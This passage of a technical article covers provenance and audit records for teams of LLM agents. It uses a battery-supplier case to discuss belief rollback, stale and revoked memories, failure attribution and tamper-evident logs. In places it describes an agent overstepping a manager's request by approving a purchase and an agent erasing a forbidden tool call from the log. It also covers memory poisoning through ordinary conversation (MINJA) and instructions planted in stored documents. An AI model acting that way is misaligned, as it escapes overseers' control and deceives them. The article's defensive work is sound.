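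The rollback starts from a faulty premise p, finds Desc(p), the set of beliefs whose chain of justifications includes p, and makes p and all of Desc(p) inactive. Some of these beliefs, such as D's claim about delivery, also have justifications outside the inactive set. For each of them, a model tries to derive the claim again from those justifications alone. If a verifier accepts the result, the system adds it as a new belief.

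He and Yu prove that, after the rollback, every active belief either never depended on p or has a new justification that excludes p, and that every belief with no connection to p survives. Both properties depend on the recorded justifications being complete, and the first also allows a verifier to approve a weak derivation by mistake.

The published procedure can also discard too much. It checks for surviving justifications only once, before it makes any repairs, so it never checks again a belief that depends entirely on another belief the system later repairs. Zhao and colleagues' method avoids this by rebuilding items in order, so that a repaired note can support a repaired conclusion.

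A third result concerns how far apart two agents' beliefs can drift. If d₀ is their initial distance in meaning, the expected distance after t updates is at most

γᵗd₀ + δ(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ),

where δ is the average error added at each step and γ, which is below 1, is the factor by which each shared update reduces the distance. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit approaches 0.2. He and Yu call the assumption about γ strong and don't expect it to hold for language models in general, only under strict rules for checking and merging beliefs.

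The measurements come from one recorded simulation. Five agents running Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old, managed 100 simulated services while the researchers injected false reports of crashes. When the operators restored only the services, the agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per incident. With semantic rollback, they made 0.15. Sharing beliefs instead of full transcripts also raised throughput from 2.6 to 12.4 transactions per second. He and Yu kept no repeated runs, exact prompts or fault rates, and they describe the results as illustrative. The baseline left the false belief in place, so the comparison can't show whether the full method does better than deleting that belief.

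### Actions that cannot be undone

Withdrawing D's claim doesn't cancel an order for 10,000 cells. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that handles each consequence of a withdrawn belief according to its type. The system revokes beliefs derived from the withdrawn one and sets affected summaries aside for rebuilding. If an action is reversible, the system logs a duty to compensate for it; otherwise, it records the action as a "leaked" effect. The team can cancel the order if the supplier accepts cancellations, but if the cells are already in customers' products, the "leaked" entry should prompt a person to consider a recall.

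MemTX also blocks irreversible actions while any agent has a draft belief waiting for a check. In 24 simulated refund cases, it was the only one of nine systems to cause no harm with any of the five models tested, although its designers wrote the cases. The block would not have stopped D, because nobody had a reason to question R on 5 March. Waiting eight days before sending the order would have been more useful, because the correction would have reached the company first.

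PACMI would mark D's approval "historical only" and rank it low in searches about the present. This is risky while an order is open, because someone needs to attend to the approval.

### Conflicting updates and branches

Suppose that on 12 March, A starts to record the correction while C, which opened the belief earlier that morning, prepares to update it with the claim that two sources confirm the pass. If the store keeps only the last write, C's outdated claim may replace A's correction.

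MemTX gives each agent a snapshot of the record to work from. If an agent tries to change a belief that another agent has changed since the snapshot, the system rejects the later change, however authoritative its source. In other conflicts, the more authoritative source takes precedence, and a person decides when the sources are equally authoritative.

An agent can get around this rule by trying again. C's program takes a new snapshot, which now includes A's correction, and submits the same claim. The write is no longer late, so the decision depends on authority instead. In tests of this situation, none of the nine systems rejected the outdated write when used with three of the five models. Checking the evidence as well as the timing helps, because C's claim still depends on the invalid R. MemTX rejects claims with a withdrawn source, but only if the record links the claim to that source.

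ESR compares confidence and dates, and does not let a belief with much lower confidence replace a certified one. This could favour the wrong belief, since D's double-counted belief had 98.5% confidence. If the agents can't settle a conflict within a fixed number of steps, ESR stops them and alerts an operator.

Sometimes the team should keep both versions for a while. A could write "the cells fail" and B "the result is disputed", each with version 1 as its predecessor. The history then has two branches, and the version number alone is ambiguous because both are version 2. The hashes of their predecessors and contents distinguish them. A later version can name both as predecessors and explain how the team resolved the disagreement. Until then, the purchasing tool should treat the belief as disputed and not act on it.

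A crash can also leave an update half finished. *MemTxn* (2026), which describes a different system despite its similar name, notes that a single change may affect the version, the pointer to the current version, an index and an event record. If the program stops after writing only the new version, agents may keep reading the old belief. MemTxn restores the complete earlier state after such a fault.

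### Stale memories

Agents are not good at noticing outdated beliefs without help. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which a new observation invalidates an old memory without directly contradicting it, and the best model scored 55.2%.

Marking the memory as invalid isn't enough either. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement. Two systems could return the old policy even though they had marked it as revoked, one by default and the other only after the researchers changed a setting. Both ranked it above the replacement, and agents then acted on it unsafely in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent read them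 reduced it to zero. Checking the old policy's source would not have helped, since it came from the company itself.

A filter works only on entries that someone has marked. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested a harder case in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. An agent checks a software library and remembers that it passed. Before the agent has to decide whether to publish the library, someone revokes a signing key that the library depends on. The announcement names only the key, so nothing in it matches the agent's memory of the library.

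The Tether system stores the exact version of each item behind a verdict. When the agent looks up a verdict, Tether follows the links through the whole store and returns the verdict as unsettled if anything behind it has failed or has a newer version. The agent then reruns the check.

| | Memory without links | Tether | Checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe publications when the failure was in a dependency | 61.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
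| Checks per request | 1.08 | 2.54 | 4.05 |

The agent could not have solved the problem by reading its context more carefully. With the unlinked memory, it published 645 of 657 faulty items when its context did not mention the failure and it decided from memory alone. It still published 199 of 318 when the context did mention the failure. Treating every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks.

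PACMI's results seem less encouraging. Following dependents reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3 out of 300, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). However, each case had only six old memories, and the model received up to five entries at once, nearly always including the new evidence. Links matter more in a large store, where the correction and the affected belief may never appear together. PACMI also had ready-made links, which real teams do not.

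### Summaries that lose their sources

Tether was much less safe when the links were incomplete. In a version of the test where the agent learned about a dependency in a different session from the verdict, the rate of unsafe publications rose to 9.4% if the dependency came first and 22.1% if it came afterwards. The agent published 1 of 370 faulty items when the chain of links was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which recorded links and failures less reliably, published 30% even in the standard test.

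Summaries often lose the links to their sources. In one set of MemTX's tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without naming the source, then acted on the summary. All nine systems failed every case with every model, because the record contained no link for them to check.

The agent framework can reduce this risk by automatically attaching the identifier of everything the agent had in view when it wrote the summary. This will add some links to items the agent ignored. Tether's results suggest the extra links are worth accepting, because false links usually led only to unnecessary checks, while removing 5% of the true links at random raised unsafe publications to 5.8%. If a summary has already lost its sources, the team should mark its origin as unknown and not let it support a consequential action until someone has traced the claim again.

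### Poisoned memories

An attacker can plant false memories without access to the memory store. Shen and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack published in 2025 that gets an agent to save malicious entries through ordinary conversation.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a test of recovery from such attacks. The researchers planted 30 false entries in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it. The score was

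harmonic mean(E, U) × R,

where E measures how much of the poison the method removed, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well it stopped the poison from returning. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does erasing the whole store.

Removing every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best result. It eliminated four of the five kinds of planted entry, including some whose origin the attackers had hidden by passing them through other entries. It did not eliminate those entangled with genuine memories. Software that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because it searched for hidden commands and leaked passwords, while the planted entries were plausible false statements. A team that needs a lasting record should withdraw entries from untrusted sources from use but keep sealed copies for investigators.

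## Querying the record

By June, the battery team's record contains two versions of D's belief, the links behind each, and a long list of fetches, messages and approvals. Few investigators will want to read all of it. They usually have a question, which they can answer only if the record has the right fields. A large record also needs indexes, which are sorted lookup tables that let a database find matching entries without reading every entry.

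| Question | Fields needed | Index on |
|---|---|---|
| What led to this belief? | Start, end and relation of each link | End of the link |
| What depended on this source? | Start, end and relation of each link | Start of the link |
| What did the team believe on a given date? | Belief identifier, `recorded`, `true_from`, `true_until` | Belief identifier and `recorded` |
| What changed between two versions? | Belief identifier, version, `previous_version` and the contents | Belief identifier and version |
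| Who authorized an action? | Policy evaluation, human approval, delegation provenance | Record hash, which `parent_event` cites |
| Which expected record is missing? | Event type, time, and the identifier that an outside system gave the event | That identifier |

### Ancestors and descendants

D's belief cites three messages, and the investigator wants to know what was behind them. Everything that led to the belief is one of its ancestors. *Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (2013) describes such questions as reachability queries, which find the items that a path connects in a graph. Nobody knows in advance how long the path will be, so the query has to repeat itself:

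```
ancestors(item, found):
    for each link where link.to = item
                    and link.relation is Support or Derive:
        if link.from is not in found:
            add link.from to found
            ancestors(link.from, found)
    return found
```

The investigator runs this function on version 1 of D's belief with an empty set for `found`. The function returns the three messages, the news article, A's note and the original R. Only R has no ancestors, so it is the only source root. The check on `found` stops the function from running forever if two notes cite each other. In a relational database, SQL's RECURSIVE clause performs the same search.

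To find descendants, the investigator swaps `link.from` and `link.to` and starts at R. The query returns A's note, the article, the three messages, D's claim about the cells, and the approval, plus D's claim about delivery if the team stored it. The withdrawal procedure uses this list to suspend everything that depends on R.

A search for causes, such as the false note about a noon deadline, should also include Trigger and Depend-on links. A Use link runs from a step to the item it read, so a search for ancestors has to follow it in the opposite direction.

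### Provenance polynomials

A list of ancestors doesn't show how the sources combine. If the report, the article and A's note had been independent, D's belief would have had the same three sources, but losing R would have mattered much less.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, solve this problem for databases by writing the sources of each result as a polynomial. Each source is a variable. Multiplication means that a derivation needs both items, and addition means that either derivation is enough. Let r be the original report, q the news article and m A's note:

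- A's message needs only the report, which gives r.
- B's message needs the article and the report behind it, which gives rq.
- C's message needs A's note and the report behind it, which gives rm.

The belief's support is therefore

r + rq + rm.

When the laboratory withdraws its result, the team sets r to 0, and all three terms disappear. Losing the article would remove only the term rq. If a second laboratory had independently reported a pass, s, a belief with support r + s would still be supported by s after r was set to 0. In slides from 2007, Green and colleagues list this kind of deletion and rules about which sources to trust as uses for their method.

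A list of sources isn't enough to tell whether a query result still has support when one source turns out to be unreliable. "Provenance Semirings" gives an example in which two results both have r and s as sources, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. Without r, the first result has no support left, while the second keeps 2s².

The same polynomial can answer different questions, depending on the values that replace its variables. If every source in the battery case counts as 1, the result is 3, which is the number of routes to the belief and also the number that misled D. If the values are true and false, with "or" for addition and "and" for multiplication, the expression simplifies to r, so the belief has support exactly when the report does. Green and colleagues prove that this works for values from any commutative semiring, a system whose addition and multiplication follow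 a few familiar rules.

The method has limits even in databases. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) notes that plain polynomials don't capture aggregation, such as sums and averages. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), capturing the polynomials slows queries, and there is no universally accepted form for difference. A team would need difference for a query such as "beliefs with support and no contradiction". D's reasoning was not a database query, so a person or a model has to decide whether D needed two sources together or could have relied on either, and a wrong decision produces a wrong polynomial.

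### Beliefs on a date and changes between versions

To find what D believed on 5 March, the investigator takes the latest version of the belief recorded by the end of that day. This is version 1, "the cells pass".

Zhang (2026), in *TGMS*, describes a graph database for language models in which every operation can take a past date and use the record as it stood then. Such a query can easily reveal later information, for example if a query for 5 March returns version 1 with the note "current until 12 March", which nobody knew on 5 March. TGMS hides end dates recorded after the date in the query, so the same question about the past always gets the same answer.

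Zhang tested TGMS on 13 questions about corrected records, asking each one three times. TGMS answered 90% correctly. A system that retrieved passages of text answered 15% correctly, all on questions about current beliefs, and two systems that kept only the latest state got none right. Seven of the questions were about earlier beliefs, which no system could have answered without keeping history. The other six were about current beliefs, so the two systems that scored zero must have had other problems.

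Comparing versions 1 and 2 shows that the claim changed from "pass" to "fail" and the source root changed from the original R to the corrected one. The investigator can also compare the whole record as it stood on 11 March and 13 March to find the correction's other effects, such as the revision of A's note and the flag on the approval. Both dates must be transaction times, because today's record shows no change in the cells themselves.

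Comparing two runs of a team is harder because the agents may take different steps each time. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) turns each run into a graph of tool calls and data, then aligns the parts that recur. The battery team could use this to see where a new assessment of the supplier differed from the one in March.

### Authority for an action

To find out who authorized the approval, the investigator reads its policy and human approval fields, then follows `parent_event` to the request that D was acting on. The investigator repeats this until they reach a request with no parent, and must check at each step that the scope covers the action.

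Suppose the record shows that an automatic policy allowed the approval, that no human had to sign off, and that a purchasing manager had asked D to "assess the supplier". The chain back to a person is complete, but the manager asked for an assessment and D made a purchase decision. The investigator should report that the policy permitted the approval and that the manager's request did not cover it.

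Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the precision of queries on structured fields like these with that of text searches. Precision is the share of returned entries that are correct. A text search for the automatic check, or guardrail, that had evaluated a harmful action returned 79 entries, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013). A text search to find out whether an agent had delegated the action returned 13 entries, again with one correct (0.077). The structured queries had a precision of 1.0 both times.

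The test by Bindschaedler and colleagues probably exaggerates the advantage. They planted the failures in simulated incidents, chose the queries themselves and used plain JSON logs as the baseline rather than a mature audit system. The guardrail comparison was also uneven, because the text search matched any entry containing "policy_eval" or "guardrail", while the structured query specified the exact rule.

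### Missing records

A query for missing records starts from a list of expected events that comes from outside the log:

```
for each event in expected_events:
    if no record has source_id = event.id:
        report event
```

For 2 to 12 March, this returns the three memory reads listed in the memory database but missing from the team's log. The database entries may show whether C opened A's note in one of those reads. Matching by identifier is safer than matching by time, since several agents may read the same note within a second.

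Software can also lose entries while processing a log. LEDGER, Kim and colleagues' tool for reviewing agents' work, adds a coverage record when it finds that rows in a transcript are missing or unfamiliar. Queries can create gaps too, because databases often return long results one page at a time. If a program reads only the first page of R's descendants, it may miss the approval. TGMS marks such a result as incomplete, along with everything calculated from it.

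### Finding the agent or step responsible for a failure

After a failure, people often want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Researchers call this task failure attribution. They usually give a language model the trace of a failed run and compare its answer with a label chosen by experts.

The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with one set of short traces and one of long ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the accuracies from the benchmark's first publication. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried five newer models on Who&When, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs, with the full input to each step, in *Seeing the Whole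 Elephant*. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5 on real-world traces.

| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When as first published, two sets | – | 25.5% and 8.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short traces (about 9 steps) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long traces (about 29 steps) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
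| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 66% | 30% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, GPT-5 | 51% | 5% |

The newer models do much better on Who&When, but on long traces they still choose a wrong step more often than the right one. Their scores on the long set differ by multiples of 3.6 percentage points, which implies that the set had only 28 traces, so small differences between models mean little.

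Better records raised step accuracy in Chen and colleagues' test. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised it from 17% to 30%, and letting the investigating model rerun the system from suspicious steps raised it to 33%. The model was also given the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. Without that answer, accuracy on full traces was 26%.

High scores can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step as the mistake, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of their failures, the agent had stopped too early, and the labelling convention placed the mistake at the end. Replay could confirm a point of no return in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method improves on the best such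 rule.

Sometimes there may be no single right answer to what caused a failure. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models each chose a root cause for each of 1,496 failures. All the valid answers matched in 766 cases, and people had to review 384. Even the experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' traces agreed only moderately well on which step to label until they discussed the difficult cases.

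Attribution also starts from a known failure, so it can miss mistakes in runs that seem successful. When Han deliberately broke a team's rules for accepting and counting evidence, the team still gave the correct answer in 43 of 72 runs. D's approval would have looked like a success until 10 March. A team should therefore search successful runs for broken rules, for example by listing every approval whose supporting messages share a source root.

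Establishing the cause of a failure, like establishing a Trigger link, requires a rerun with something changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also calls for an unchanged replay to check that it behaves like the original run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly scores diagnoses by whether changing the chosen step fixes the outcome, and notes that an effective fix need not target the earliest cause. In the battery case, the approval would not have happened if D had counted the three messages as one report, or if the laboratory had reported the failure correctly. Chen and colleagues' definition would probably select D's step, because weighing the evidence was D's job and the team could still have avoided the mistake there. Selecting that step is a judgement about responsibility, which can't be settled by replaying the run.

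### Trace, relational and graph stores

The battery team's 25 links would fit in any database, but the choice matters for a company with thousands of agents.

| Store | Works well for | Works less well for |
|---|---|---|
| Trace store, which keeps the entries of each run in order | Reading one run from start to finish | Finding which output fed into which later step |
| Relational database | Dates, versions, approvals and missing records | Long chains of links |
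| Graph database | Ancestors, descendants and patterns of links | Simple lookups, in some tests |

The measurements of database performance are rather old. *Evaluation of Provenance Serialisations for Astronomical Provenance* (2024) compared the graph database Neo4j with Fuseki, which stores data as three-part statements, on up to about 150 megabytes of simulated records. Fuseki loaded data and ran most simple lookups faster. Neo4j was usually faster at following patterns of links, especially in larger datasets, and Fuseki timed out on the largest data-flow query. The paper also describes an earlier comparison in which Neo4j outperformed the relational database MySQL on every query about the structure of a graph. MySQL was better at looking up data, except in large databases with realistic contents.

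A team can use more than one store. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for scientific computing that can use a document database for filtering, a simpler store for rapid writing and a graph database for following links. If several stores hold copies of the same record, one of them has to be authoritative. In TGMS, this is an append-only event log, from which it can rebuild identical contents in two different databases. The battery team could keep a similar log, start with relational tables and add a graph database if recursive queries become slow. It could then replace either database without losing the record.

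### Language models as query tools

Most managers can't write a recursive query, but a language model could translate their questions into queries. Souza and colleagues tested this with 20 questions about runs of a small artificial program, a chain of mathematical calculations. GPT-4's queries scored an average of 0.06 out of 1 when it had only basic instructions, and 0.97 when it also had examples, a description of the fields and written guidelines. The guidelines, which covered matters such as which field to use for time, helped more than the field descriptions. Examples with guidelines scored 0.92, while examples with field descriptions scored 0.56. Language models graded the queries, and the models tested are now old, so the improvement is more informative than the exact scores.

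The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, often wrote queries using fields that did not exist. A database will usually reject such a query, so this mistake is easier to notice than a valid query that answers a different question. In a live demonstration with a real chemistry program, a scientist asked how many atoms were in the parent molecule, ethanol. The system answered 81 instead of 9 because it had added up the atoms in ethanol and all the fragments in the data. Questions about how data and tasks depended on one another were the most prone to error, which is a concern for a record whose main purpose is to show those links.

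Zhang limits the damage a model can do by having it only plan a query from a fixed set of 13 operations and later put the result into words. Ordinary software does the searching and arithmetic. The plan may contain an identifier only if it appeared in the question or an earlier step returned it. Each claim in the answer has to cite the step it came from, and a program checks most kinds of claim against that step's results. Before this check, 21 of 270 answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with none of 268 afterwards.

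An answer that passes the check can still be wrong. In its main test, TGMS answered only 41% of 94 questions correctly with the same 14-billion-parameter model. This was far better than the 15% for a model that wrote its own database queries, although Zhang designed the operations and the questions together. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a simpler check that confirms every identifier, file path and number in an answer appeared in the output of some tool. It would probably have accepted the answer of 81 atoms, because the faulty query had produced that number.

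Stored documents can also contain text that looks like an instruction, and a model that reads them may follow it. TGMS marks stored text as data before showing it to the model. The battery team should do this too, since its record contains documents from a supplier's laboratory and the open web.

A model that investigates the record should return record identifiers with its answer so that a person can check it. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system for finding patterns in large collections of traces, requires a trace identifier and an exact quotation for each piece of evidence. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the trace. But a model asked how many sources supported D's belief could still answer "three" and correctly cite rec-0031, rec-0034 and rec-0036, the messages from A, B and C. The reviewer would find the mistake only by tracing those records back to R, so the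 model should also have to return the query it ran and the source roots.

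## Making alterations detectable

A query returns whatever the database holds, including an entry that someone rewrote in April. Suppose a manager let the order for the cells go ahead after 12 March, and a cell later caught fire. The company would now prefer the record to show that the team never read the correction. A record is tamper-evident if a stated check would reveal that someone had altered it. Whether the check works depends on who made the change and what they control.

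### Four possible adversaries

| Adversary | What they control | A change they might make |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Nothing at first, perhaps a copy of the log in transit | Edit the copy so that R reports something else |
| Agent | Its tools, and through them perhaps the log's files | Remove a forbidden tool call |
| Administrator | One machine, including the recorder and often its keys | Rewrite the database underneath the recorder |
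| Operator | All the company's machines, keys and backups | Delete 12 March everywhere and produce a new history |

Zhang's recorder can stop an agent from tampering with the log, but it doesn't protect against an administrator, who could edit the storage and then rebuild every hash to match. Detecting this would require protected hardware and copies of the log's hashes outside the machine, both of which Zhang leaves for future work.

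Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an adversary takes over the recorder's machine at some point and then tries to edit an entry, delete entries, reorder them, or equivocate, which means showing different, internally consistent histories to different checkers. No single technique detects all four attacks, so designers combine several.

### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

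prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function. The `previous_record` field in the record of A's fetch does this job. Suppose that rec-0058 records the team reading the correction and rec-0059 records version 2 of D's belief. If someone changes a word in rec-0058, its hash no longer matches the one stored in rec-0059. Correcting the value in rec-0059 changes the hash of that entry too, so the mismatch moves to rec-0060. Removing an entry or swapping two entries breaks a link in the same way.

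The chain does not reveal a change to its newest entry, because no entry follows it.

A hash chain also gives no protection against someone who can rewrite everything that follows the change, because computing a hash requires no secret. The operator can delete all the entries for 12 March, link the first entry of 13 March to the last one of 11 March, renumber the rest and recompute their hashes, which makes the file consistent again. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source recorder for agents, describes the same method being used to remove the entries for an embarrassing day. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, recording an entry with its hash typically took 48 millionths of a second, so redoing 100,000 entries would take about five seconds.

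A checker who receives only the new file will find nothing wrong with it. But if the supplier had kept just the 64-character hash of the last entry from the evening of 12 March, the deletion would be obvious, because no entry in the shortened chain would have that hash.

### The Merkle tree

Checking one entry against the end of a chain means recomputing every hash in between. With a million entries this is slow, and it requires the operator to hand over far more of the log than the question concerns. A Merkle tree shortens the proof. A program hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. Here is a tree for seven entries, where L0 to L6 are the hashes of the entries:

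```
                root
              /      \
            k          l
          /   \      /   \
         g     h    i     L6
        / \   / \  / \
      L0  L1 L2 L3 L4 L5
```

To prove that the entry behind L3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and the hashes L2, g and l. The checker hashes the entry to get L3, combines it with L2 to get h, combines h with g to get k, and combines k with l. If the result equals the root, the entry was in the tree. The checker learns nothing about the text of the other six entries.

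The number of hashes needed is at most log₂ n, rounded up, for n entries. With SHA-256, each hash takes 32 bytes:

| Entries in the tree | Hashes in the proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 224 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |

Zhang's recorder produced proofs of exactly 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries.

A tree can also prove that a log has only grown. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify this *consistency proof* in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, for public logs that anyone can search for wrongly issued website certificates. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log above had three entries. The operator now supplies L2, L3, g and l. The auditor combines g with L2 to recompute the old root, then uses all four hashes to compute the new one. If both match, the first three entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.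 For a log of n entries, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, so 672 bytes are enough for a million entries.

The auditor checks both proofs against a root. An operator who rewrites the log can also compute a new root, and every proof against the new root will succeed. The auditor therefore needs a root that the operator can't replace.

### Why a tree should not duplicate its last leaf

Seven entries don't divide evenly into pairs, and designers have handled the leftover in different ways. Bitcoin's software repeated the last hash whenever a level had an odd number of them. In *CVE-2012-2459 (block merkle calculation exploit)* (2012), a developer disclosed that, as a result, the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] have the same root, so the root doesn't identify a single list.

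If c is an order for 10,000 cells, one version of the log contains the order once and the other contains it twice. Both match the root the company published, so the supplier could use the longer one to demand payment for 20,000 cells.

The Flight Recorder's prototype also duplicates the last leaf when the number of entries isn't a power of two, which is the usual case because it normally puts 100 entries in a tree. A program that checked only the tree would miss a repeated entry. The harm is probably limited because each entry also has a sequence number and a link to its predecessor, and a repeated entry would have the same ones as the original.

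Certificate Transparency avoids the problem by never copying a leaf. For a list of n entries, let k be the largest power of two smaller than n. The root of the list is

MTH(Dₙ) = H(0x01 ‖ MTH(D[0:k]) ‖ MTH(D[k:n])),

where ‖ joins two strings, D[0:k] is the first k entries and D[k:n] is the rest. A single entry d has the hash H(0x00 ‖ d). With three entries, k is 2, so the hash of c goes up a level unpaired and joins the hash of the first two. With four entries, the program combines the third and fourth before joining them to the rest. The lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have different roots.

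Without the prefixes 0x00 and 0x01, someone could join two hashes from inside the tree and present the resulting 64 bytes as an entry, and the proof would succeed.

### Chained epoch roots

A log that is still growing needs a rule for when to compute a root. The Flight Recorder closes an *epoch* after a fixed number of entries and builds a tree over them. If the trees were independent, an operator could discard a whole epoch and every remaining tree would still be valid. The recorder therefore links each epoch to the previous one:

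Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

where Mₜ is the root of the tree for epoch t and Rₜ is the *epoch root*. The first epoch has no predecessor, so the formula uses 32 zero bytes in place of one. If epoch 6 disappears, R₇ no longer matches any root that the checker can compute. Proving one entry out of 100 now takes seven hashes to reach Mₜ and the previous epoch root to reach Rₜ, or 256 bytes in all.

Until an epoch closes, only the hash chain protects its entries. An operator who deletes the entries for 12 March can recompute the epoch roots as well as the hash chain, because neither calculation uses a secret.

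### Signatures and the Schneier–Kelsey limit

If the recorder signs each epoch root with a secret key, an outsider or an agent can still rebuild the hashes but can't sign the new roots. The agent must not be able to use the key, so a separate service that accepts entries only from the recorder should hold it. The signature adds little protection against an administrator who controls that service, and none against the operator, who owns the key.

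An ordinary key has another weakness. A thief who steals it on 8 March can sign a false entry dated 2 March. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published a remedy in 1998. The logging machine starts with a secret A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it computes the next key from the current one and destroys the current one:

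Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ).

It also stores a tag with each entry,

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ),

where Yⱼ is the hash chain's value at entry j. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. An intruder who arrives after entry j finds Aⱼ₊₁ and can't work backwards to Aⱼ, so entries up to j are safe from forgery. The intruder can delete them, but the trusted machine will notice the gap when it next receives the log.

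The trusted machine knows A₀ and could forge the entire log, so the scheme only shifts trust to that machine. According to *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), later designs combined this protection of old entries with public verification, which reduces the need for a private verifier.

Schneier and Kelsey also state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker gains control of the logging machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. Suppose an intruder takes over the team's recorder on 8 March. On 12 March, the intruder could make it record that A fetched R again and found the verdict unchanged. This false entry would have a correct hash, a valid signature and a place in the tree. An investigator who learns of the intrusion has to estimate when it began and treat all later entries as unverified.

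Cryptography cannot prevent deletion. It can only reveal it, and only if someone who knows what to expect eventually sees the log or notices that it is missing. Preventing deletion takes a physical medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

The less often a machine sends its log elsewhere, the more of it an intruder can destroy. Schneier and Kelsey let the designer choose how often to send it. They say a machine that might be compromised every minute should send its entries once or twice a minute, while a safer one can wait longer.

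### Anchors, witnesses and equivocation

An anchor is a hash deposited outside the operator's control. If the company had deposited the epoch root covering 12 March, the history without that day would produce a different root, and anyone with access to the deposit could see the mismatch. Of the techniques described so far, only anchoring constrains the operator. It fixes what the log contained by the time of the deposit, including any false entries.

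Even an operator who deletes nothing can deceive people by showing them different logs. Suppose a company keeps two logs that agree up to 11 March. It shows the supplier a log in which the team read the correction on 12 March, and demands a refund. It shows the safety regulator a log in which the correction never arrived. Each log has a sound chain, a sound tree and valid signatures, so the supplier and the regulator can find the fault only by comparing what they received. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the operator of a certificate log can get around their checks in this way, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms address the problem.

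One such mechanism is to publish the anchors where everyone sees the same list, such as the public blockchain that Bindschaedler and colleagues use. If a recorder posts two different roots for one epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. This rule depends on readers knowing which account belongs to the recorder. An operator with two accounts could anchor a different history from each, then direct the supplier to one and the regulator to the other. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want the operator to publish the account's identity separately, for example in a signed statement. It would be sensible to do this before any dispute arises.

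A *witness* is an independent party that keeps a record of the log's latest state. *Halo-record* describes a witness that stores the number of entries and the hash of the newest one. An auditor can later recompute the log's hashes up to that entry and check the result against the stored hash. According to Help Net Security, a witness run by the company that keeps the log proves nothing to that company's customers.

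A transparency log regularly signs a *checkpoint*, which contains its size and root. The specification *tlog witness* requires a witness to verify, before countersigning a new checkpoint, a consistency proof connecting it to the last one that witness signed. If the proof fails, the witness may keep the request, because a validly signed but inconsistent checkpoint may be proof of the log's misbehaviour.

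A countersignature from one witness shows only that this witness has seen no conflicting history. *tlog cosignature* therefore describes clients that require countersignatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum. If a checkpoint needs countersignatures from q of n witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints can both reach the quorum only if at least 2q − n witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, the operator needs to corrupt one witness. With a quorum of four, the operator must corrupt three, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

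People who receive the log can also compare their versions directly. In VCT, which Xing and colleagues designed for conversations with chatbots, the user and the server both sign a root covering the whole account, and the user's devices exchange these signed roots over encrypted channels. If the server has shown two devices different histories, both conflicting roots carry its signature, so its operator can't plausibly deny either one. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar scheme for groups of machines, in which each machine records the others' latest hashes in its own log. The battery company and its supplier could do a crude version of this by emailing each other their newest hashes every Friday.

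### Whom the checker must trust

All these arrangements replace trust in the operator with trust in somebody else, and Bindschaedler and colleagues compare them by who must be trusted. The last column below adds what a dishonest operator could still attempt.

| Method | Whom or what the checker trusts | What the parties must agree on first | What a dishonest operator could attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
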